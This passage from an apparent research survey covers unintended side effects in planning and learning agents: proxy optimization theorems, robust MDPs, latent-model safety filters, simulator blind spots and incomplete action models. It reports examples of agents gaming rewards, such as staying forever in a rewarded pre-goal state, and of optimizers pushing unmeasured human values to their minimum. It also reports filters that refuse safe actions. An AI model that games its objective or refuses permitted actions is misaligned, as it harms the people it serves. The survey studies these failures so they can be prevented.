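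*Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) builds reduced models for constrained problems of this kind. It assumes that all cost functions are continuous, so a small change in state makes only a small change in cost. This assumption suits harms that depend on speed or temperature, but not harm to a rug, which jumps from 0 to 10 at the rug's edge. A cell that straddles the edge mixes the two values, however small the cell is.

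A test for merging states has to compare the harm each action causes and where the action leads, so that the predicted harm holds for whatever policy the planner chooses. Similar optimal values aren't enough, even if the designer calculates those values for harm. Suppose a robot can start from either of two doors, and can reach its goal harmlessly from both if it takes its time. The least possible harm is then zero from both doors, but the quickest route from the second door crosses the rug. A planner that merges the doors because their least possible harm is equal, and then minimizes time, may do no harm from the first door and 30 units from the second. The optimal value for harm measures what an agent would cause if it tried to avoid harm, whereas this planner tries to save time.

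### Harm that frees resources for the task

When the two routes tie, dirtying the rug doesn't help the robot. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, analyzes situations in which harm does help, because everything people value competes for the same resources. Their model has four parts:

- The world has several attributes that people value, each with a lowest possible level.
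- People's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses up more of the resource.
- A robot fully optimizes a continuous proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends up at its lowest level. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts.

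The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. The four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below 0. Utility is then highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If the system instead maximizes a proxy, the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.07 each and the other two fall to 0. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, while people's utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

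The second theorem describes when the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that any change to the world, if taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy can lower utility to any level if the lowest possible level of an ignored attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness this doesn't hold in general.

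In an example from *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), people value x + y, the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only x. People do best when x and y are each about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Neth sets the lowest level of y at 0, and the table adds two lower minimums.

| Lowest level of y | x after optimization | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
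| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering y from 0 to −100 raises x by less than 0.08, but a robot that optimizes only x will do it anyway.

Neth has two objections to the second theorem. First, it doesn't prove that optimization makes people worse off than they were before. For example, if x and y both start at 2 and neither can fall below 0, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, but if both start at 3, it falls from 6 to 4.25. Second, the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do damage even when utility has such a limit.

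Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some ignored attribute is currently above its lowest level and every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present one. The first theorem then implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off. In the content example, the highest total with one attribute at 0 is about 17.3, so the condition holds for any starting total above that. This condition seems more useful to a designer because it compares possible outcomes with the present state and doesn't require unlimited harm.

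The first theorem doesn't apply to the room with two equal routes, because keeping the rug clean there uses no resource that the task needs. The harm occurs because the agent is indifferent between the routes, so a better planner does no more damage than a worse one, and any penalty for crossing the rug prevents the harm. When the bare route takes seven pushes, keeping the rug clean makes the trip slower. A better planner is then more likely to find the shortcut across the rug, and the penalty for taking it has to be worth more than one push. Some methods instead set a slack, the amount of task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects.

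Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify a case where harm can't occur. If the robot keeps every ignored attribute at its starting level, and the proxy values the others as people do, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. For example, suppose the content system starts with ad revenue and engagement quality at 3 and diversity and well-being at 5, for a total of 16. If it keeps diversity and well-being fixed, it can raise the first two to 5 each, for a total of 20. Without that restriction, it ends at 14.1. They acknowledge that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is difficult. Like an impact penalty, this approach also requires the planner's state to include those attributes.

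### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP allows for errors in the model by planning for the worst case. The designer specifies how far each action's true transition probabilities might be from the estimates, and the planner searches for the policy whose worst-case return within that range is highest.

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use robust MDPs to replace an existing policy with a better one. They bound the loss from trusting the estimated model. If the estimated transition probabilities for each action are off by a total of at most e, and rewards lie between −R and R, the loss is at most 2γRe / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, R = 1 and e = 0.01, that is 7.6, when the total discounted reward can range from −20 to 20. Their method chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement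 over the existing one. If it can't guarantee an improvement, it can keep the existing policy, so the result is never worse than that policy.

They call a policy safe if its true return is at least as high as that of the existing policy. The return includes only what the reward measures. Suppose the robot's existing policy takes an eight-push route over bare floor, and the planner finds a six-push route over the rug. If the estimates for the new route are accurate enough, the method can adopt it as a safe improvement, and harm rises from 0 to 30.

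Robust planning does protect against some of the omissions that earlier methods used to save time. The adversary can move probability to any state in the model, including states with an estimated probability of zero. Suppose the estimated model leaves out the chance that a push slips and breaks a vase. If e is 0.1, the adversary can move 0.05 of the probability from the intended outcome to the slip. If the model has a state for the broken vase and a cost for it, the planner accounts for this risk.

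Neither the adversary nor the planner can account for a dirty rug if no state represents it. If a state does represent it but the reward doesn't depend on it, the adversary gains nothing by choosing that state. Petrik and colleagues assume that the true reward is known and say that extending the method to estimated rewards is straightforward. That extension wouldn't necessarily protect the rug. If the penalty for any push might be up to 10 higher than estimated, the worst case adds 10 for every push on both routes, so two six-push routes still tie. To make the planner prefer the route that avoids the rug, the designer would have to specify more uncertainty about pushes over the rug, which requires knowing where the rug is.

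### Objectives that are almost right

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an objective with only a few mistakes can still lead to a lot of harm. They call an agent's objective catastrophic if, whatever the starting point and method of optimization, the outcome approaches the worst possible one by human standards as the agent gets better at optimizing.

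In the simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and people give each a value from 0 to 1. Developers can guarantee that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a certain share of the states. If people don't value any state at exactly 1 and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic objective can satisfy this guarantee whenever the guarantee allows the values to differ in even one state.

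In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, with a train approaching each. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. An objective that copies the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash is right about three of the four settings, yet it makes the agent crash the trains. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so an objective could be right about more than 99.9999% of them and still rank the worst one highest.

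The test is more effective if people consider some states perfect. If 10 states out of 100 have a value of 1 and people use at least three different values, a catastrophic objective must misvalue at least 11 states, because it has to undervalue all ten perfect ones and overvalue the worst. If states are continuous, no such test is strict enough, because however small the permitted error, some catastrophic objective can match people's values almost everywhere except for a narrow spike in value at the worst state.

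Cross and colleagues also extend the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to objectives that include every attribute but trade them off differently. When the set of possible states is bounded, some such objective drives utility down to η if and only if there is a state with utility of η or less on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. In the content example, the frontier includes a state with ad revenue at 10 and everything else at 0, for a total utility of 10. An objective that counts all four attributes with the wrong tradeoffs can therefore lead to lower utility than the objective that ignores two of them, which reached 14.1.

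These theorems show that catastrophic objectives exist, not that developers are likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues emphasize this, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. An error that affects only the worst state out of a million would be a remarkable coincidence. Still, the results show that a high rate of agreement is not enough to limit harm, because an optimizer looks for the state with the highest score rather than picking one at random, and that state may be the one with the mistake.

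*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an easier mistake for designers to make, which is to give a small reward for a step toward the goal. In its example, the agent earns a large reward each time it reaches the goal but must then wait a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the agent can reach it once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the designer also gives 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's reward, for each step spent in the state just before the goal, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

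### Safety information lost in learned models

Many robots now plan with a learned world model that, like MuZero's, compresses observations into an internal state. This compression maps different physical situations to the same state, much as removing a feature does.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which such a model is perfectly accurate and the harm is unlimited. The physical state has two variables, and the model keeps only the first. The second has no effect on the first, but it grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero, and the danger increases with it. If it starts at 0.01 and doubles every minute, it reaches about 10 after ten minutes and more than 10,000 after twenty. Throughout, the internal state and the robot's actions are the same as in a run where the second variable stays at zero. The model's prediction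 error is therefore zero, and no monitor that uses only the internal state and the actions can detect the danger.

They also prove a bound for less extreme cases. Let h(x) measure how safe the physical state x is, with negative values meaning unsafe. Physical states that share an internal state form a "fiber", and the fiber defect is the furthest that h can fall below its value at a chosen reference state on the same fiber. If the controller keeps the internal state within a safe region according to the model, then

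h(x) ≥ −(m + D),

where m is a margin for the model's prediction errors and D is the largest fiber defect. The bound requires D to be finite and the model not to overstate safety at the reference states. D is finite if the danger from the discarded variable has a ceiling, or if the variable stays within bounds because its effects die out. Since the bound itself is negative, a designer who wants h to stay at zero or above has to build the margins into the safe region from the start.

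Among learned models of a cart balancing a pole, the fiber defect indicated which models had a useful safety bound, but the prediction error did not.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, observed how missing safety information affected a real robot. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The robot lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when its world model was trained on both ordinary and infrared images, but failed 85% of the time when the model was trained only on ordinary images.

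A simple accuracy test made the second model look better than it was. A classifier using that model's internal representation of the images identified overheating with 87% accuracy, compared with 97% for infrared. But most of the images showed safe temperatures, so a classifier could score well while missing much of the overheating. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe images equal weight, the accuracies were 63% and, for infrared, 98%. Training with infrared images made the robot safer even when it later had only the ordinary camera, but also more cautious.

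A filter that refuses risky actions can limit harm even with a poor internal state, but it may also refuse many safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure these unnecessary refusals. They group recorded actions into cells of similar internal states and actions, and define the "overlap" as the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one unsafe action. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to refuse every unsafe action in the data. Suppose 5 of 100 recorded pushes at some position were unsafe because they were over a rug, and the internal state doesn't include the floor. The filter can stop those 5 only by refusing the other 95 too.

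More flexible filters give each action a risk score and refuse those above a threshold. Mootz and colleagues use recorded unsafe actions to set the threshold so that the probability of accepting a new unsafe action is no higher than a chosen limit, such as 5%. A 5% limit requires at least 19 recorded unsafe actions, and the new ones have to come from the same distribution. Someone must also define what counts as unsafe, so a filter trained to prevent collisions does not guarantee that rugs are protected.

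They compared three ways of training a filter for a task in which a ball has to get past a block. The first used the internal state of an unchanged world model, the second added safety labels to the world model's training, and the third trained a separate network on the camera images using only the safety labels. The third had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. The block's position is visible in the images, so this result suggests that the world model's compression had discarded or blurred information that the separate network kept. The wax experiment is weaker evidence about compression, because an ordinary camera records little about temperature and a second network can't recover information that is missing from the images.

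*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes an internal state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. It warns that a feature's being irrelevant to reward is not evidence that it is irrelevant to harm. Direct evidence is still limited. The main compression studies it cites tested agents distracted by irrelevant backgrounds and measured task performance, but did not establish which parts of the internal state represent a physical hazard. The survey also found few studies that trace an error from a model's prediction to its physical consequences.

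## Blind spots in agents trained in simulators

Many robots and driving programs learn by trial and error in a simulator before they run in the real world. If the simulator lacks a feature, it merges states that differ only in that feature, as happens when a designer removes a feature from a model to save computing time. But in the simulator's case, nobody chose to merge the states, and there is no fuller model to compare with.

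*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. On a real road, the car keeps driving when an ambulance approaches, although it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help, because the simulator never rewards pulling over. The car's estimate of its uncertainty may not help either. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which the car perceives an ambulance as a big white car. It has learned to drive near big white cars, so it is confident in the wrong action. The paper calls the regions where an agent errs in this way blind spots.

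*NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator found a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services and demanded a solution from manufacturers. A gap in a simulator is only one possible cause, since a car can also recognize an ambulance and still respond badly.

Most research on moving agents from simulators to reality deals with incorrect parameter values, such as friction that is set too low. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) shows that the problem is different when the simulator's state has fewer features than the real one, because the agent then sees only part of the state. Designers then need methods that use the history of observations to correct the simulator. This history can distinguish some states that look alike. For example, a white vehicle that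 has just driven through a red light is more likely to be an ambulance.

The 2025 review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* measures the mismatch as the average difference between simulated and real outcomes over the situations a robot meets. It argues that designers don't have to eliminate this difference, because a robust policy can work despite it. But an average can hide a blind spot. If the difference in any one situation is at most 1, ambulances that appear in one step out of 10,000 add at most 0.0001 to the average.

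### What counts as a blind spot

The agent's policy π gives an action for each observation o, and many real states s can produce the same observation. A teacher, which may be a person or a program with better sensors, sees the real state. The teacher's judgment A(s, a) is 1 if action a is unacceptable in state s and 0 if it is acceptable. An observation o is a blind spot if

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that produces o.

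An observation is a blind spot if the agent's action is wrong in even one of the cases that produce it. For example, if one big white vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, "big white vehicle behind" is a blind spot, even though driving on is right 199 times out of 200.

Retraining the agent on the teacher's feedback would not solve this, because the agent has to choose the same action for all 200 vehicles. It would either ignore every ambulance or pull over for every white van. Similarly, the box robot without a surface feature could not learn a penalty that applied only to rugs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and train a second model to estimate the probability that each observation is a blind spot. When that probability is high, the agent asks for help.

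### Why the labels are noisy

The teacher can provide feedback through corrections or demonstrations. With corrections, the agent acts and the teacher stops it whenever its action is unacceptable. Any action the teacher does not stop counts as acceptable. With demonstrations, the teacher does the task while the agent compares each of the teacher's actions with the one it would have chosen. A match counts as acceptable and a mismatch as unacceptable.

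The merged states make both kinds of feedback less informative. The teacher judges a particular vehicle, but the agent records the label for the observation "big white vehicle". A single unacceptable case makes the observation a blind spot, so one objection is enough to identify it, but approvals can't rule it out. If one vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, there is a 90% chance that the first 20 labels will all be acceptable.

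Demonstrations add a second source of noise, because more than one action can be acceptable. If the teacher changes lanes behind a slow truck where the agent would have braked, the agent labels braking as unacceptable even though it would have been safe.

### Combining the labels and training the classifier

To combine the labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method from 1979 for estimating how often observers err. It works as follows:

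1. Average the labels for each observation to get a first guess at whether it is a blind spot.
2. From these guesses, estimate what share of all observations are blind spots, and how often safe observations and blind spots receive each label.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each observation is a blind spot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Corrections make step 2 easier, because a safe observation never receives an objection. Suppose the algorithm estimates that 10% of observations are blind spots and that a blind spot draws an objection a fifth of the time. After five acceptable labels, the probability that an observation is a blind spot is

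0.1 · 0.8⁵ / (0.1 · 0.8⁵ + 0.9) = 3.5%.

After 20 acceptable labels, the estimated chance that an observation is a blind spot is about 0.1%. The algorithm uses the same objection rate for every blind spot, so it can miss rare dangers. The ambulance observation draws an objection once in 200 labels, so it will probably receive 20 acceptable labels before its first objection, and the algorithm will rate it as almost certainly safe.

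Ramakrishnan and colleagues then train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict blind spots in observations the teacher never labeled. They give more weight to labels with higher confidence. Blind spots are usually rare, so a classifier could be right most of the time by labeling every observation safe. The researchers therefore repeat the blind-spot examples in the training data until the two classes are equally common. This makes the classifier predict too many blind spots, so they set aside 30% of the data and use it to choose a threshold at which the share of observations flagged matches the share estimated by Dawid-Skene.

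The agent asks the teacher for the best action wherever the predicted probability of a blind spot is above the threshold, takes that action and then returns to its own policy. The threshold does not depend on how bad a mistake would be. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that designers can lower it where mistakes are worse than extra questions, and suggest that later versions weigh the harm of mistakes against the burden of questions. That calculation would need more than the probability of a blind spot. Even if "big white vehicle" is certain to be a blind spot, the chance that a given big white vehicle is an ambulance is only 0.5%, so a car that asks every time would ask 199 unnecessary questions for each useful one.

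### Two games

The experiments use two simple games, each with a training version and a "real" version that has an extra feature the agent can't see. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle under falling fruit. The real version sometimes drops bad fruit on the right half of the screen, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under one. In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and learns to fly high before swooping through the gap. In the real version, some pipes are copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near them.

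The teacher was a program trained on the real version. A strict teacher accepted only the best action, and a lenient one rejected only serious mistakes. The table gives F1 scores in Catcher for observations not in the feedback. F1 combines the share of flagged observations that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the classifier flags, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Feedback | Strict teacher | Lenient teacher |
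|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, actions compared | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

In the "reviewed" condition, the teacher checks the mismatches after each demonstration and says which of the agent's choices were actually unacceptable. The high scores for random states show that ambiguous labels can be resolved when they cover all the states evenly. But nobody can place a real car in random situations, so the lower rows are the relevant ones.

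Ramakrishnan and colleagues also compared Dawid-Skene with taking the most common label for each observation and with giving the classifier every label without combining them. Dawid-Skene did much better than both on random states, but no better than taking the most common label on demonstrations by a lenient teacher.

The next table shows the Flappy Bird results when the agent used the classifier to decide when to ask. Each cell gives the reward and how often the agent asked.

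| Agent | Strict teacher | Lenient teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 (100%) | 12.66 (100%) |
| Never asks | −318.77 (0%) | −316.17 (0%) |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | −151.15 (25%) | −373.46 (5%) |
| Demonstrations, actions compared | −197.84 (20%) | −186.46 (23%) |
| Corrections | −147.21 (21%) | −125.44 (14%) |

With corrections from a lenient teacher, the agent closed 58% of the gap in score between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14% of the time. That is a good improvement for the amount of help it needed, but a score of −125 is still worse than a single 100-point penalty.

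### Demonstrations or corrections

Demonstrations cover only the situations a competent teacher gets into, so they miss the ones where the agent needs help. In Catcher, the teacher keeps well away from bad fruit, so the agent gets no labels for positions underneath it. With corrections, the teacher watches the agent act and stops it as it heads toward danger.

With a lenient teacher, reviewing the mismatches in demonstrations made the Flappy Bird agent do worse than one that never asked the teacher. The review should improve demonstrations by removing false objections, but those objections had led the agent to ask early, and the teacher's answers had kept it out of danger. Once the review marked those early states as safe, the agent stopped asking and flew high past copper pipes.

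Corrections also miss some states, because the teacher steers the agent away before it reaches the worst ones. If a game starts close to a bad fruit, the agent has no labels for its situation. The method in the 2020 paper uses the corrections to learn how the game moves from one observation to the next, then copies each objection to the observations that would probably have followed. This raised the reward in both games, but it may mark some safe observations as blind spots. Adding corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations also helped.

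A better classifier does not always lead to better behavior. In another Catcher experiment, with 50,000 labels, the researchers replaced the perfect demonstrator with one that chose at random among acceptable actions. The accuracy of the combined labels rose from 48% to 93%, because the varied demonstrations made safe observations and blind spots easier to tell apart. But the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. Dawid-Skene had underestimated how common blind spots were, so the threshold was too high and the agent asked for help about half as often.

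The 2020 abstract states that relaxing the assumptions of a perfect teacher and a perfectly trained agent improved performance. This is true of the labels, but the reward with both assumptions relaxed was 17.7, well below the original 44.9. Rewards were much higher than with varied demonstrations alone when a perfect demonstrator provided a third of the labels, used to set the threshold, and a varied one provided the rest, used to train the classifier.

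### When the human has blind spots too

The methods so far assume that the teacher is right. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and lets control pass back and forth between the agent and the human. In the paper's driving example, the agent has practiced among cars and trucks but never met an ambulance, while the human knows how to respond to one but drives badly near trucks.

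They also assume that the car's sensors can pick up something related to ambulances, which it learned to ignore because it made no difference in the simulator. This is an easier problem than a feature the car cannot sense at all. The method has four steps:

1. Record the human driving, and find which of the car's sensed features help to predict the human's actions.
2. Discard any feature that adds nothing to the ones the agent already uses. Those that remain are the features the agent was missing.
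3. Label the blind spots. The agent gets one where its action differs from the human's and a missing feature is present. If the actions differ without such a feature, the method treats this as a slip by the human. The human gets one wherever, in the simulator, the human's predicted action would do much worse than the agent's.
4. Train one classifier for each of them. The agent drives if its probability of being in a blind spot is no higher than the human's, and otherwise the human drives.

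The driving test, on a simulated three-lane highway, and a test in a version of Catcher both used a program in place of the human. In both tests, shared control earned almost as much reward as a controller trained in the real version to choose between the two drivers, and far more than either driver alone. When the researchers made the simulated human err at random, shared control did better than that controller, which had learned to rely on a simulated human that made no such errors.

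The feature selection in steps 1 and 2 was essential. The trees were green in the simulator and red in the real version. Without feature selection, the method treated the red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control. A detector that flags anything new would make the same mistake.

The hand-off rule picks the driver less likely to have a blind spot, without checking whether either driver is safe. If the agent's probability of a blind spot is 0.90 and the human's is 0.95, the agent drives. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say they do not handle situations where both have a blind spot. A car in such a situation would need a third option, such as stopping.

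### What the agent can't flag

All these methods rely on blind spots being correlated with something the agent can observe. If ambulances are usually big and white, the agent can learn to ask about big white vehicles, but if it can't tell ambulances from other vehicles, it can only flag all vehicles or none. In the 2019 paper's example, a noisy feature that picks out only 30% of ambulances still lets the car hand over control for those 30%.

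Someone also has to notice the missing feature and raise an objection. In the experiments, "unacceptable" meant a large loss of reward in the real version, so damage not reflected in the reward would not have counted. A human teacher could object to a dirty rug, but only if they noticed the rug and cared about it.

People also react more slowly than programs. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 meters during a one-second reaction, so the agent may attach a person's objection to the wrong observation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues list this delay among the problems that would arise in tests with real users, along with the much smaller number of labels people can provide.

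*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) included a user study. Its robot learned to predict how well it would manage alone and how much a person's intervention would help, and it sent more alerts when it expected help to be useful. In simulation, it outperformed rules based on a fixed threshold or score. In the user study, the robot explored better and its supervisors had less work, while their trust in it stayed about the same. These results are about exploration, so they show that a robot can ask for help at useful moments, but not that it will ask when a feature is missing.

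### Missing features in learned world models

Many robots now train inside a learned world model instead of a hand-built simulator. The model lacks any danger that is missing from its training data. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained such a model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. They tested safety filters, which replace an action if the model predicts it will lead to a crash.

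One existing filter, UNISafe, trains a group of models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. The models all made the same mistake, so their disagreement was no greater inside the slippery zone than outside it, and it stayed below the alarm level until the car crashed. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether its safety estimates are consistent with each other but also failed to prevent a crash.

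Cao and Bansal's filter compares the state the model predicted with the state inferred from the next camera image. It uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then judges an action by the least safe state within that radius. The error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

They also tested the filters on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When the model received images about two thirds of a second old, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. But in a simulated test with a changed model, where the arm had to move a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures, although it often stalled before finishing.

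The new filter has a modest guarantee. With the settings for the tomato task, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/N of the steps, where N is the number of steps. This limit is 62% for a run of 100 steps. The guarantee covers prediction errors, not accidents, and assumes that new runs resemble those used for calibration. The filter works only if the missing feature changes the sensor readings before the harm occurs. A slippery road changes them at once, but an ambulance that moves like other traffic may cause no unusual error until it is too late.

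Kim and colleagues, whose wax experiment showed the effect of a missing temperature reading, also had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that looked the same whether it was empty or full of rice. A model trained only on camera images could recognize a spill after it happened but could not predict one. In 50 trials with a full bottle, it estimated the risk at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor made this error for only one movement.

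The researchers then made both robots more cautious, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. Each robot poured from the full bottle in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, which was harmless to pour, the robot with the touch sensor poured 60% of the time and the one with only a camera poured 18% of the time. This calibration made the camera-only robot about as safe as the other, but the camera-only robot refused most harmless pours because it could not tell full bottles from empty ones.

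Developers also use world models to test agents, so a feature missing from the model can hide mistakes the test should find. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained on recorded driving is reliable only for actions the recorded drivers took. They compared two driving models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better visual quality was worse at following the actions it received, so a developer who chose the more realistic-looking model would get a less reliable test.

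They propose requiring a model to report which conditions its training covered and not evaluate an agent outside them. But they acknowledge that no method for detecting when an agent is outside those conditions works across different kinds of robot. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results for near-collisions and other dangerous moments separately from normal operation, because a good average can hide failures in those moments.

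## Planning with incomplete descriptions of actions

Classical planners such as FF work from short lists of facts that a person can read and check, whereas nobody can read through a learned world model to see what it lacks. The designer who wrote the lists can often say which entries are doubtful, and the planner can then prefer plans that don't depend on those entries.

A classical planner represents a state as the set of facts that are true in it, and each action by three lists:

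- preconditions, the facts that must be true for the action to work;
- add effects, the facts that the action makes true;
- delete effects, the facts that it makes false.

Researchers call this format STRIPS, after an early planning program. To predict the result of an action, the planner removes the delete effects from the current state, inserts the add effects and leaves every other fact unchanged.

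Suppose the box robot has an action "push the box from the hall to the study". Its precondition is "box in hall", its add effect is "box in study" and its delete effect is "box in hall". If the way to the study crosses a rug, a complete description would also delete "rug clean". If the designer leaves out this delete effect, the planner predicts that the rug will still be clean after the push. Adding "rug clean" to the goal doesn't help, because in the model every push leaves the rug clean.

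A missing add effect such as "wall scratched" hides harm in the same way. A missing precondition more often makes the robot fail at its task, so someone is likely to notice.

### Counting the risks in a plan

Planners assume that unlisted facts stay the same because a designer would otherwise have to list every fact that each action leaves unchanged, which is impractical. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, keep the assumption but try to rely on it as little as possible. Their method lets the designer rule out particular gaps in a description, for example by stating that an action does not make a certain fact false, and treats all other gaps as possible.

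Their program then looks for four types of risk in a plan:

- An action might destroy a fact that a later action or the goal needs.
- An action might have an unlisted precondition that is false when the robot gets to it.
- An action has a listed precondition that will be false, according to the model.
- The plan depends on an effect that the model doesn't list.

The last two types occur only in plans that fail in the model, and such plans are worth considering only if no other plan exists. For plans that work in the model, the program finds the risks in one pass from the last action to the first, keeping track of the facts that earlier actions must still supply.

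Suppose a robot has to carry a box through an open door and switch on a lamp. If it carries the box first, switching on the lamp might undo the delivery. If it switches on the lamp first, this might close the door, and carrying the box might then turn off the lamp. Carrying the box first is therefore the better order, with one such risk instead of two. The program can also favor an extra step, such as opening the door again just before the robot goes through it. It then doesn't matter whether an earlier action closed the door, although the extra step may have an unlisted precondition of its own.

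Garland and Lesh prove that a plan with no risks cannot fail, provided that everything the model does list is correct. Having fewer risks makes success more likely but does not guarantee it. A plan can even fail when another plan with all the same risks, plus additional ones, succeeds, because the second plan may happen to include an action that repairs the damage.

To test the method, they generated artificial planning problems, hid some preconditions and delete effects from FF, and checked its plans against the complete descriptions. In one experiment, the plans differed only in the order of seven actions. Of all 195,254 plans, 76.7% succeeded, compared with 87.6% of the tenth with the fewest risks. In another, each of ten steps offered a choice of two actions, and the success rates were 74.7% for all plans and 85.4% for the tenth with the fewest risks.

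They used artificial problems because small omissions in the standard problems that came with FF made almost every plan fail. A designer would soon notice such omissions. The missing effect on the rug would not make any plan fail, because no later action needs a clean rug. For the same reason, Garland and Lesh's program would not count it as a risk unless the rug were part of the goal.

### Unknowns that cause failure together

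Counting risks one at a time can mislead when two unknown facts cause a failure only in combination. In *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, Weber and Bryce (2011) therefore track combinations of unknown facts. The designer lists possible preconditions and effects, and the planner treats anything not listed as impossible. Weber and Bryce chose this default, the reverse of Garland and Lesh's, because the designer has less to write when only a few gaps are possible.

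Their planner, DeFault, attaches a logical formula to each fact and action in a plan, describing the circumstances in which the plan would fail to achieve it. One of their examples is a plan with three actions and five unknowns. The plan fails in any of these cases:

- the first action needs a fact that is false at the start;
- the first action deletes a fact that the second action needs;
- the second action deletes a certain fact and the third action turns out to need it.

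Five yes-or-no unknowns give 32 versions of the model, and the plan works in only 6 of them.

Counting versions takes too long in large problems, so DeFault can instead count the smallest combinations of unknowns that cause failure. The example has three such combinations, two single unknowns and one pair. DeFault compares plans by how many single unknowns are enough to cause failure, and uses larger combinations only to break ties.

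In one test problem, an agent collects treasure on a grid with bridges. A troll under a bridge may take everything collected so far, which is a possible delete effect. Compared with a version of DeFault that ignored the unknowns, a version that tracked only single unknowns found a better plan 629 times and a worse one 155 times across all the problems. But it solved only 1,075 problems within the time limit, while the version that ignored the unknowns solved 1,751.

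### Plan robustness

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2013) turns such counts into a probability. Nguyen extended the work in a 2014 thesis, *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models*. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati followed with a journal article, *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017).

The designer annotates actions with possible preconditions, possible add effects and possible delete effects. The designer can give each annotation a weight between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the precondition or effect is real. If the designer gives no weight, the planner uses ½.

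A completion is a full model that results from deciding, for every annotation, whether it is real. With K annotations there are 2ᴷ completions, and the method assumes that one of them is the true model. The robustness of a plan π is

R(π) = Σ Pr(D), summed over the completions D in which π reaches the goal.

Pr(D) is the probability that D is the true model. It is the product of w for every annotation that is real in D and 1 − w for every annotation that isn't, where w is the annotation's weight.

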